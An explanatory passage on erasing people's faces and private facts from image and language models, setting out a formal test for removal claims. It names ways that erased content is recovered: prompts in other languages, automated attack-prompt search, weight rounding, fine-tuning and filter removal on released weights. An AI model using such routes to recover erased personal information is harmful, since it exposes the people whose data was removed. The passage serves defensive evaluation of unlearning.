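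A hosted model can still be attacked. Asking in another language still worked about a third of the time after ERUF. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) also describes programs that use a separate model to find attack prompts, without access to the generator they target. A company may also round its model's weights or fine-tune the model after handling a removal request, which could bring the person back without any attack.

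Xu and colleagues therefore tie any claim of removal to specific conditions. Let $V_{p,a,h}$ be the amount of the person's information that a test finds through route $p$, with access $a$, at time $h$ after the removal. The claim requires

$$V_{p,a,h} \le \epsilon_p$$

for every route, kind of access and time that the developer has promised to cover, where $\epsilon_p$ is the largest acceptable amount for that route. They also require that the model's other abilities survive. For a hosted service, the list could be limited to what users can do, but it should include tests after each later update.

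Suppression is much weaker protection once a company releases the weights. The company can no longer monitor or withdraw copies, and anyone who has one can round the weights to lower precision, train them further or remove an added filter. However, a determined attacker may not need any information left in the model, because someone with enough photographs of a woman can teach her face to almost any open generator. Even perfectly removing a face therefore mainly stops casual users, and suppression may work nearly as well.

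The objection doesn't hold for private facts. An attacker who wants a stranger's home address can't train a model on an address they don't have. If the address remains in the released weights, the attacker could learn it by recovering it, so the developer has to remove it before release.
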